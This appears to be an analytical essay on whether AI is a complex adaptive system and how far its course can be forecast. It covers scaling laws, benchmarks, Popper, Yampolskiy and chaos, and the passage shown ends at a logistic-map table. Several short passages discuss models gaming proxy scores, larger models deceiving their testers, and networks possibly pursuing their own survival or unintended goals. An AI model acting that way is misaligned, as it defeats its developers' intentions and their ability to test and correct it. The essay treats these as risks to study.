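# AI as a complex adaptive system, and how far its future course can be predicted

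## What a complex adaptive system is and what it means to predict one

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings, so the behavior of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Economies, ecosystems, immune systems and cities are the usual examples. Some researchers have added artificial intelligence (AI) to the list, and a few conclude that nobody, including the companies that build the most advanced models, can foresee its course. Others answer that AI has improved along measurable trends for years, and that forecasts that extended those trends have often been close. The disagreement matters because, if AI could cause a catastrophe, a government that saw the danger three years ahead would have options that it would lack if it learned of the danger on the day.

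Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply the idea of a complex system to AI and take their definition from the economist Herbert Simon's 1962 lecture, *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon declined to define a complex system formally, but he roughly meant a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction finds it "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole".

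Simon's "not trivial" is much weaker than "impossible", and he was rather hopeful. He observed that complex systems are often hierarchies of subsystems, as cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs. Where the subsystems affect one another only weakly, a scientist can study each almost on its own. Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable". *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, objects that small initial differences can grow into large differences in outcome, which makes it doubtful that anyone can separate the influence of one connected subsystem from another's. Both points seem fair, so for any given system we need to find out how strongly its parts affect one another.

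Simon's parts need not learn anything. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, the computer scientist John Holland (2006) added the requirement that a complex adaptive system have many interacting components, often called agents, that "adapt or learn". Holland's agents act at the same time and follow conditional rules (if this signal arrives, do that), which they revise as they go, mostly in ways that improve their performance. In *Plectics*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann (1996) described a complex adaptive system as one that finds regularities in the data it receives, compresses them into a model, or "schema", and uses the schema to predict or to act. The results then favour some schemata over others. Scientific theories and genotypes are both schemata. To apply Holland's definition, one looks for a population of agents, while Gell-Mann's can apply to a single brain or computer program.

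### An example: new roads that fill with traffic

When a city widens a motorway to cure its traffic jams, the new lanes tend to fill up. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) used data on 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They found that a ten per cent increase in the length of interstate lanes meant ten per cent more driving on interstate highways, so each lane ended up about as full as before. Residents drove more, lorries made more trips and new people moved in. Very little of the extra traffic came off other roads.

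Adaptation is the easiest property to see here. A wider road makes each trip quicker, so people take trips they used to skip, and some of them choose a house further out. Emergence is the appearance, in a whole system, of properties that its parts do not have singly. Congestion is such a property: no single car is congested, and no driver sets out to produce a jam. (Among AI researchers the word usually has a narrower sense, an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have.)

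A feedback loop is a chain of effects through which a change strengthens or weakens itself. Negative feedback weakens the change, as when a faster road attracts cars that slow it down again. Positive feedback strengthens it. The road network may have some positive feedback too, if new roads attract residents and planners then build more roads where the population is growing. Duranton and Turner took this possibility seriously because it would mean that traffic causes roads as well as roads causing traffic.

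Nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to causes. A few hundred extra cars can bring a motorway to a standstill at rush hour but have no effect when it is empty at night. In the Braess paradox, a new road makes the whole network slower because each driver picks the route that is quickest for one car, and together they clog the stretches they share. Duranton and Turner call such cases pathological in a footnote and leave them out of their model.

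Finally, path dependence means that past events constrain present options. To separate cause from effect, Duranton and Turner needed something that would predict where highways lie today without depending on today's traffic. They used an early plan of the interstate network, the routes of expeditions that explored the country between 1835 and 1850, and the main railway lines of 1898. The method works only because the routes nineteenth-century explorers chose still help to predict where the lanes are. Gell-Mann called chance events with such long-lasting consequences "frozen accidents". In one of his examples, Henry VIII became king of England because his elder brother died.

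The road network has all the properties that lead people to give up on prediction, but economists can state its average response to added capacity in one number. Caltrans, California's transport department, uses a calculator that sets this response at 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. The department acknowledges that the extra driving in any particular region will differ from the average, and it has commissioned research on difficult cases such as bridges and tunnels. Classifying something as a complex adaptive system therefore settles less about whether it can be predicted than one might expect.

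### Three systems that share one name

"AI as a complex adaptive system" can refer to three different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The smallest such system is one neural network during training. A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called its weight. During training, the network makes predictions about examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The units and weights are the system's parts, and the training data are its surroundings. In *Competition among different schemata*, a 1997 Web of Stories interview, Gell-Mann named neural nets as an example of complex adaptive systems on computers. But this kind of adaptation usually stops when training ends, because developers generally fix the model's weights, and millions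 of people then use the same unchanging model.

A deployed model together with its users and other software can still adapt, because the people and the software change around the model. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that estimate house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the estimates, which moves real prices, and those prices become the data for the next estimates. Alignment means getting a model's behaviour to match what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues in part that a model could pass every agreed test of alignment and still have unforeseen effects, because it enters a society full of feedback loops and other AI systems and changes that society by acting in it.

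The widest system includes laboratories, chip makers, investors, rival companies and states, and regulators. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) treats developers, deployers and users as agents who respond strategically to rules and markets. Each response may make sense for the firm, but together they may defeat the purpose of the rules, for instance when companies shift a risk elsewhere or comply only superficially. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues also work mostly at this scale in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*. They note that a few American and Chinese companies hold most of the technology, and that these companies' interests diverge from those of governments.

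Kolt and colleagues apply the label to AI systems, their development and their environments together. This is defensible because the three affect one another. For example, a surprising ability in one network can bring in investment, which pays for the next training run. But it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. A network's abrupt acquisition of a skill in training doesn't imply that spending on chips will be erratic, and the unpredictability of markets doesn't imply that nobody can estimate the next model's test scores. Simon's question about how tightly subsystems bind one another applies here too.

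### What one might forecast

People who ask whether AI is predictable may have any of five things in mind.

A prediction about AI's future may be about its inputs. The input researchers cite most is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, which has become substantial since models began to reason at length before answering. Other inputs are money, data and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Much of next year's inputs can be predicted from existing budgets and building plans.

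Predicting AI may mean predicting its average progress. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. For a language model, the error is large when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. In the simplest form, L = kC<sup>−α</sup>, where L is the error, C is the compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 10<sup>−α</sup>, so a developer can estimate the error of a very large model before paying to train it.

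Prediction error means little to anyone outside the field, so researchers also score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses all the scores together to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

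The evaluation group METR measures progress in another unit, the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human times. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a given success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the task, and the model itself may finish in minutes or fail.

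Forecasting whether the next model will have a particular ability, such as finding a certain kind of security flaw or deceiving its testers, is a different problem from forecasting its average error. Kolt and colleagues hold that scaling laws predict average error, but that the specific abilities that come with lower error remain highly unpredictable. Caltrans faces a similar contrast between the average response to a new lane and the traffic on one bridge. Researchers dispute how sharp the contrast is for AI.

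Predicting when an ability will arrive adds sources of error to predicting the ability itself. Suppose a milestone needs a thousandfold increase in a quantity that doubles every six months. That is about ten doublings, so the milestone is five years away. If the true doubling time is eight months, the wait is closer to seven years. If the milestone really needs a millionfold increase, it is ten years away at the original pace, so a forecaster can have the trend right and still miss the date by five years by misjudging how much growth the milestone requires.

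Effects on society, the last of the five, depend on people as much as on machines. LaForge and colleagues describe irreducible uncertainty about both the path of the technology and its economic and political impacts. Someone could correctly forecast every benchmark score for ten years and still be wrong about wages, elections or wars.

### Numbers, odds and end states

Forecasts also differ in form. A point forecast gives one value, such as "this will happen in 2030". A probability forecast assigns probabilities across a range of values, such as a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 90% by 2045. Gell-Mann thought that physics itself gives only probabilities for alternative histories of the universe, and that partial ignorance of the present and the difficulty of calculation make the future even less certain. On that view, asking for probabilities does not mean that prediction has failed.

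Probability forecasts have to be checked in groups, because a single event cannot show whether a stated probability was right. A common method is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25 and gives no information, so 0.25 is a natural baseline. The forecast range is how far ahead a forecast still does better than a simple baseline like this. For weather it is a week or two, after which the seasonal average does as well. The forecast range is unrelated to METR's time horizon, which measures what a model can do now.

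Predicting where a system will end up is also different from predicting how it will get there. A marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, whatever route it takes. Similarly, in Duranton and Turner's model, driving increases until one more trip is worth no more to a driver than the time, and to a lesser extent the money, spent on it. An economist can work out that point without knowing which families will move house or when. Conversely, early in an epidemic, doctors can often predict next week's cases quite well but have little idea how many people will have fallen ill by the end.

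People can be confident about one kind of prediction for AI and have no view on another. One person is sure that machines will eventually outperform people at all work, but has no opinion on which decade it will happen in. Another has a precise forecast of next year's benchmark scores, but none of when the trend will change. Holland's account gives some reason to distrust confidence about the end state, because agents that keep revising their rules rarely reach equilibrium, and a system that never settles has no resting point to predict. The end state might still be foreseeable for other reasons. The distinction matters to somebody worried about catastrophe, because knowing the end state gives little protection against dangers along the way, such as a badly timed accident or a panicked response by a rival state, while uncertainty about the path is no comfort if the end state itself is dangerous.

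## The case that AI is a complex adaptive system

Most people who call AI a complex adaptive system do so because they worry about controlling it. Engineers make a bridge safe by understanding its girders and joints and adding a margin for error, and these researchers doubt that anyone can make advanced AI safe in the same way. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest version of the argument in his 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Its chapter on complex systems covers neural networks, the organisations that train them and the politics around both.

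### Networks that nobody designed part by part

Hendrycks begins with two kinds of system that people can understand through their parts. In a bicycle, each part acts on the next in a fixed order, so a person can follow the motion from the pedals to the wheel. A box of gas has too many particles to follow, 10<sup>23</sup> or so, but they are independent enough that a physicist can average over them and get simple laws about pressure and temperature. Ant colonies and economies also have too many parts to follow, and the parts affect one another too much for averages to work. Hendrycks therefore defines a complex system as one whose interconnected parts jointly produce features that nobody can, in practice, derive by studying the parts in isolation.

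In a neural network that recognises cats in photographs, the early layers tend to respond to edges and the later ones to shapes and whole objects. But there is usually no single unit that detects ears. Many units respond a little to ears, and any one of them may also respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to explain the network by finding the units for ears, whiskers and paws and showing how it combines them. Networks also often learn the same function more than once, so a researcher who switches off one part may learn very little about what that part did.

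Developers train neural networks without assigning jobs to particular units. Hendrycks grants that training involves some control from above, because the algorithm pushes the whole network towards lower error. But the division of labour inside the network comes from interactions among its parts, much as an ant colony sends out more foragers when some ants find food, although no ant gives the order.

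A developer who dislikes something a model does usually cannot find and delete the responsible line, as a programmer could with ordinary software, and has to train the model further and see what happens. Hendrycks acknowledges that researchers have traced some tasks to particular components, but rarely and with huge effort.

### Systems that push back

A system can be hard to explain and still easy to steer. Hendrycks relies mainly on cases from outside AI to argue that complex systems resist steering. In 1989 Mexico City began to bar drivers from the road on certain days, according to the last digit of their number plates. Emissions fell at first and then rose above their old level, because people bought second cars, often old and dirty ones, to use on the forbidden days. The organisers of the 1994 Caribbean Cup, a football tournament, tried to discourage draws by making a goal in extra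 time count double. Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals and was leading 2–1 near the end, so it tried to score an own goal to force extra time.

Hendrycks compares such systems to a ball in a valley, which rolls back down when someone kicks it up the slope. People in Mexico City wanted to drive a certain amount, and when a rule restricted their driving, they found a way around it. Hendrycks admits that these explanations of particular cases are largely speculative.

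Critics object that such stories tend to describe a single attempt, when governments and engineers can make many and learn from how the system responds each time. This is a good objection, and Hendrycks supplies much of the evidence for it. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967, using vaccination and close tracking of outbreaks, and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which has since started to recover. An intervention can also remain worthwhile when the system adapts to it. Bacteria evolved resistance to antibiotics, and by 2019 resistant strains were killing more than 35,000 Americans a year, but this was far fewer than the roughly 200,000 American lives that antibiotics saved each year, according to an estimate from the early 2000s.

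"Hard to control" should therefore mean "hard to control at the first attempt". That is a weaker claim, but it is still worrying if the first failure might be irreversible, or if the system changes faster than anyone can learn from it. Both conditions could hold for AI. Developers replace their models every few months, and what worked on one model may not work on the next. Hendrycks does not really dispute the objection. He says that making AI safe will take trial and error, just as drug companies need clinical trials because theory cannot predict all of a drug's effects on the body.

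### Goals that nobody stated

Complex systems also tend to pursue aims that differ from their official ones. Hendrycks imagines a politician who wants to improve people's lives and focuses on jobs as a means to that end. Eventually jobs become the aim, and the politician approves a factory that will probably leak toxic waste. Something similar happens in companies when a department gains power and uses the firm for its own purposes. An AI agent that breaks a long task into smaller ones, or hands parts of it to other agents, might lose sight of the original task in the same way.

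There is some direct evidence for networks. Developers often train a model on a proxy, a score that stands in for what they really want. Hendrycks describes a study in which models past a certain number of parameters suddenly got much higher proxy scores while doing worse at what the designers intended. The models were exploiting a badly chosen score, which is a real danger but not the same as a goal arising within the system. The bolder claim, that networks will come to seek their own survival and growth as bureaucracies often do, rests mostly on the analogy.

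### Neurons are not agents

The analogy with drivers, bacteria and firms may not hold for neural networks. Those agents each have something to gain or lose, and each adjusts its own behavior. An artificial neuron just combines some numbers and passes on the result, and only the training algorithm changes its weights. A neural network therefore has no obvious candidates for the adapting agents in Holland's definition, and the lessons of Mexico City's traffic may not apply to it.

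One reply from researchers who hold the complex-systems view is that agents might form at some level between the neuron and the whole network. A single brain cell is not much of an agent either, but a group of them can sustain a compulsion, such as obsessive cleaning, despite the sufferer's efforts to stop, and can even generate reasons for continuing. A cluster of artificial neurons might similarly persist when developers try to train it away. This is possible, but brains evolved and keep learning throughout life, so experiments are needed to find out whether anything similar happens in artificial networks.

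The other reply is that a deployed model is surrounded by agents, namely its users. Users look for prompts that make it misbehave. If a writing assistant makes one style of prose easier than others, that style may spread, enter the training data of later models and become hard to dislodge. The chatbot Tay began to make racist and sexist comments soon after it went on Twitter, and Hendrycks presumes it learned them from other users. People are clearly adaptive agents, so this reply works for a network together with its users. But it doesn't address the network alone, and it gives no reason to think that a network on a laboratory's own computers will resist the people training it.

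A defender could also reject Holland's requirement. David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, did roughly this in a podcast that a commenter quotes in *complex systems research as a field and its relevance to ai*, an online discussion. All complex systems, Krakauer said, "internally encode the world in which they live". Brains, microbes' genomes and computers can qualify, but a hurricane doesn't, however intricate its winds. A trained language model would seem to fit this definition, as it fits Gell-Mann's, but much less follows from meeting it. A genome in a laboratory freezer encodes the world its organism lived in, but it doesn't resist what people do to it.

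### Five properties at three scales

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, avoid the puzzle about neurons because their label covers far more than the network. They list five properties that AI shares with other complex systems: nonlinear growth, unpredictable scaling and emergence, feedback loops, cascading effects and susceptibility to catastrophic failures. (In the preprint, they called the last of these tail risks, meaning rare outcomes with very large harm.) They add that the properties vary a good deal across kinds of AI. It helps to ask whether researchers have observed each property at the scale of the network, the model with its users, or the industry.

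The evidence for nonlinear growth is about the industry. Kolt and colleagues report that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that the datasets for language models have been tripling yearly. This growth is nonlinear because it is exponential, but steady exponential growth is among the easiest trends to extrapolate, so it doesn't show that the industry is unpredictable. The troublesome kind of nonlinearity, in which effects are out of proportion to causes, shows up clearly inside networks. Hendrycks explains that adding a little noise to a picture of a cat can make a network confidently misclassify it. Developers can't remove this nonlinearity entirely, because a network whose layers did only linear operations would be no more capable than a single layer.

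Researchers also report emergence in networks. Kolt and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-3, which in 2020 could pick up a new task from a few examples, although it differed from earlier models mainly in size. They also cite OpenAI's o3, which in late 2024 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, when earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected AI to take several years to solve the problems. Kolt and colleagues compare such jumps to water freezing, as does a participant named Zhang in *Complex systems science in the AI era*, a published conversation among complexity scientists. Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are.

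Researchers also disagree about whether sudden jumps count as emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, accept that language models, like brains and economies, are systems that adapt or learn. But they call a property emergent only if it allows a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking individual molecules. On this account, emergence makes a system easier to predict and control, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually infer from it.

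The evidence that language models have emergent properties in this sense is still incomplete. One of the better candidates is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board that looks like a compact model of the game. But another study later described the network's workings as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence that the network relies on this representation to make its predictions to be weak. They also quote researchers at Anthropic who found that a language model's mechanisms could apparently be described faithfully only by an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This seems to me better support for Hendrycks than any jump in a test score, because people must study a system with no short description by trial and error.

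### Feedback, cascades and catastrophic failures

Feedback is easiest to see between models and their users. A recommender system, the software that picks what a person sees next, offers more of what the person chose before, which strengthens that preference. Feedback can also occur among AI systems alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a study in which echo chambers made up only of AI systems formed and came into conflict. In the AI industry, feedback runs through firms and governments as companies adapt to new rules. These companies are literally agents in Holland's sense. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that a rule's most significant effects may appear long after it comes into force. The case is weaker for a single network. Training is a kind of feedback loop, because each error changes the weights that produce the next one, but for most models training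 ends before release.

Kolt and colleagues are more cautious about cascades. Their main example is a power cut that brings down the internet, which causes further power cuts, and they write that similar things "could—and perhaps already do" happen in AI. Researchers have observed that AI failures tend to occur together. Many products rely on the same few models and inherit the same defects, and a model that produces insecure code tends to give malicious advice as well. These shared weaknesses are worrying, but they differ from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next.

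At every scale, the case that AI is prone to catastrophic failure still rests on analogy. Kolt and colleagues point to financial crashes, and imagine a faulty AI system at a wastewater plant that releases untreated sewage and harms people and marine life far away. Because such failures are rare, a few years without one would be only weak evidence that AI lacks this property.

### If "complex" only means "poorly understood"

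If a complex system is defined as one whose behaviour people cannot derive from its parts, then it is circular to say that AI is hard to predict because it is complex. Hendrycks comes close to granting this when writing that complexity can be a feature of our understanding of a system. Superconductivity, the ability of some very cold materials to carry electricity without resistance, once looked like a complex phenomenon, but it became a fairly simple one when physicists realised that the electrons were moving in pairs. A participant in *complex systems research as a field and its relevance to ai* has a related complaint, that one textbook's definition of a complex system is loose enough to cover anything.

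The circularity objection succeeds against Hendrycks's working definition but not against one such as Holland's, because anyone can check whether a system contains agents that adapt to one another without first asking whether it is hard to predict. The claim that such systems are hard to predict is then an empirical one, and it is false of some features of some systems, such as the average response of motorway traffic to a new lane. Under this kind of definition, calling AI a complex adaptive system does not by itself show that it is unpredictable. Those who use the label have to show, for each feature of AI, that adaptation makes that feature unpredictable.

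Hendrycks also suggests placing systems on a spectrum, according to how much information one needs to predict them at a given scale. This is a better idea than a yes-or-no label, and it yields a surprising result for AI. One of the textbook's seven hallmarks of complexity is that properties follow power laws. An animal's metabolic rate rises with the three-quarters power of its body mass, so an elephant five times as heavy as a horse burns about 3.3 times as much energy. Scaling laws for language models are power laws too, and researchers at the AI company DeepMind fitted one with separate terms for model size and data:

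L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is again the average error, N is the model's size, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. The formula needs only two facts about a model, while predicting the model's answer to one particular question might require all of its weights. AI is therefore near the simple end of the spectrum for predicting average error and near the complex end for predicting individual answers.

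Hendrycks's textbook allows that some complex systems have general short-term trends that people can forecast. For example, people can predict that a January day in the northern hemisphere will be colder than a June day, though not whether it will rain. Hendrycks doubts that such forecasts will work as well for AI, because AI is new and there is little past data, and doubts even more that anyone can predict its long-term course. So a person can hold the complex-systems view and still expect next year's average progress to be on trend.

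### From complexity to catastrophe

A complex system can be dangerous partly because testing its parts separately doesn't show how they will behave together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term systemic risks for harms that arise from the way AI systems interact with one another and with markets, elections and other institutions, even when every system works as its designers intended. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* likewise concludes from emergence that harm can occur even when no component is defective and nobody has made a wrong decision.

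Hendrycks illustrates the point with the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, which killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. One explanation blames the workers who let water into the wrong pipes. Another blames managers who had neglected safety equipment and training for so long that some accident was bound to happen. Hendrycks prefers the second kind of explanation and expects that after a serious AI accident people will ask which product failed and overlook the competition that led its makers to cut corners.

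Testing can also fail because a system changes as it grows. Trying to deceive its testers would not help a small model that cannot do it successfully, so tests on it would find no deception. The behaviour might appear only in a larger model that is good at it. This could happen in a single network without any interaction with society. The worry depends on whether dangerous abilities give warning signs as models grow, which experiments can test.

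Kolt and colleagues argue that tight connections let a failure in one place spread to others, making the worst outcomes far worse than typical ones. They accept that an AI system in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks. But complex systems can also be resilient. An ant colony is hardly affected by the loss of a few foragers, and in Mexico City the habit of driving outlasted a government's attempt to change it. Hendrycks says that complex systems resist outside disturbance except near a critical point, like a sandpile so steep that one more grain may set off an avalanche of any size. To argue that complexity creates a risk of rare but very large harms, one therefore needs to know how close the system is to a critical point. Kolt and colleagues regard the degree of connection between AI and other systems as central to that judgement, and they leave it to future work to examine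 it in particular settings.

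## The case that prediction is impossible in principle

Most researchers who call AI a complex adaptive system conclude only that its course is hard to predict. Some writers go further and argue that prediction is impossible in principle, so that no amount of data, computing power or cleverness would help. They draw on four arguments, about superior intelligence, future knowledge, chaos and computation. Each is partly right but rules out less than it first appears to.

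### Predicting something smarter than oneself

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has the shortest argument. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person and then reasons by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
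4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The idea goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write a story about intelligence greater than our own, the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the LessWrong forum, explains the point with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. They therefore could not build a superhuman player and still predict its every move.

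Predicting an agent's decisions doesn't always require being as smart as the agent. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the words "without machine aid", which matter because a programmer with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves without being any good at chess. The proof also concerns predicting all of an agent's decisions, whereas a beginner can often guess individual ones, such as a chess program recapturing a queen. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no player can surprise them by being smarter. And even a rather stupid program can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people tend to overlook, as Yampolskiy acknowledges.

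Yampolskiy's conclusion is also more modest than the title. He says that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, but allows that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

Outcomes are often easier to predict than actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous, made this point in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak chess player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster will guess that each of them will make whatever move looks best to the weak player. The belief that Kasparov is better changes only the weak player's prediction of how the game will end. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict a single turn and yet be sure of arriving.

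A prediction about how a process ends need not come from adding up predictions about its steps, and *Vingean uncertainty* gives an example. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, say 5% to each of twenty legal moves. RandomBlue is an imaginary program that picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The forecaster's predictions for any given turn are the same for both programs. But the forecaster expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because a strange move is probably a good one if Deep Blue chose it and a blunder if RandomBlue did.

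This reply to Yampolskiy only works when the forecaster knows the agent's goal and knows that it is capable enough to achieve it. Deep Blue's programmers knew both, but AI developers often train models on proxies for what they want and can't be sure what the models have learned to pursue. So the chess example shows that people can sometimes predict the results of superior intelligence, but not that they can do so for an AI whose goals they don't know.

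Knowing which goal an AI will reach is also not enough for safety. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many routes lead to any goal and that the great majority are unsafe. If we predict that a friend will drive to the airport, the prediction is correct even if the friend gets there by driving along the pavement. In chess, the rules limit the damage. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI agent with a bank account and an internet connection isn't confined to a fixed set of moves.

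Some predictions can be made without knowing the agent's goals. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing agents. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics forbid. These are fair points, but physical limits such as the speed of light are of little help in planning for the next five years.

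Vinge was less pessimistic about prediction than the people who quote him. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", but it also dates that arrival to between 2005 and 2030, largely by extending the steady improvement of computer hardware. It lists some signs that would come first, such as the automation of higher and higher level jobs. On this view, people can foresee roughly when superhuman intelligence will arrive, though the event itself may surprise even the researchers who cause it, and they can foresee very little of what follows. This gives no reason to distrust a forecast of what next year's models will score on a benchmark.

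### Knowing tomorrow's discoveries today

The philosopher Karl Popper had a different target. Marx and others claimed to have found laws of history by which one kind of society must give way to the next, and Popper called this sort of theory historicism. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper claimed to have refuted it on purely logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument, which has five steps:

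1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists have a misguided aim, and historicism collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper granted that this was not a proof. He later published a formal one, which was supposed to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific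 methods.

*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023) distinguishes two versions of the argument that scientific discoveries can't be predicted. The first, from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, is about new concepts. To predict the invention of the wheel, a person has to explain what a wheel is, and whoever can do that has already invented it. The second is about evidence. Even if someone can describe a discovery beforehand, they won't have enough reason to believe in it until someone makes it. The first version seems to me much stronger. Gravitational waves are a counterexample to the second, because physicists described them a century before anyone detected them and had good reason to expect them, as the theory that implied them had passed other tests.

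McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and managing land. Marx predicted a revolution, but capitalists learned from his books where the dangers lay, which helped them avoid it.

Popper allowed some social prediction. An economist can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and Popper's argument applies only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. This exception helps less in forecasting AI than in forecasting tax receipts, because new knowledge is a large part of AI progress. If Popper is right, AI should be among the hardest subjects to predict.

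Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper makes future knowledge unpredictable by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows them now, but this doesn't show that there will be any such things. The criticism of his logic is right, but it does little to help a forecaster. As the article accepts, the past is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated, and it would be odd if they stopped now.

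A better reply is that predicting what people will discover is different from predicting how fast they will make discoveries. Vinge's hardware trend stayed steady for decades, even though every generation of computers needed inventions that engineers had not yet made when the previous one went on sale. In the same way, a forecaster can estimate how quickly algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed for a given task without knowing what the new algorithms will be. *Unpredictability of the Future of Science* makes a related point about nuclear fusion. Governments fund expensive experiments without knowing whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, because they can predict that the experiments are good enough to find out.

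Popper's defenders can answer that content and rate are not fully separate, since a single discovery could change the rate. Somebody might find a much better way to train models, or a reason why the current way stops working, and the old trend would then be useless. How worrying this is depends on whether progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones, because with many small ones the surprises tend to average out. Logic can't settle which is true of AI, or whether AI doing its own research will change the rate.

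The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim. According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, he holds that science cannot predict any phenomenon whose course new ideas will affect, and that even assigning probabilities to such phenomena is a mistake. This view has had some influence on the AI debate. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* credits Deutsch's work with changing the mind of someone who had believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat.

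Deutsch's claim is hard to believe in full. Medical research affects how many people die each year, but insurers still forecast next year's deaths well enough to stay in business. His point about bias is more persuasive. People can usually see a problem before anyone has found its solution, so serious forecasts will tend to be too gloomy, as Malthus's was. This is a serious reason to doubt predictions of an AI catastrophe, but not a decisive one, because future discoveries may include new dangers as well as remedies, and some remedies come too late.

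### Chaos

A system is chaotic, roughly, if small differences in where it starts grow exponentially into large differences in where it goes. The argument from chaos to unpredictable AI would run like this:

1. In a chaotic system, a small error about the present state grows exponentially.
2. Every measurement contains some error.
3. So after a limited time the error is as large as the system's whole range, and a prediction of its exact state is worthless.
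4. The course of AI is chaotic.
5. So nobody can predict the exact course of AI beyond a limited time.

The first three steps are sound, and a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator shows why. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4x(1 − x). Then do the same to the result, and keep going. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. Here are two runs whose starting points differ by one thousandth:

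| Step | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 |

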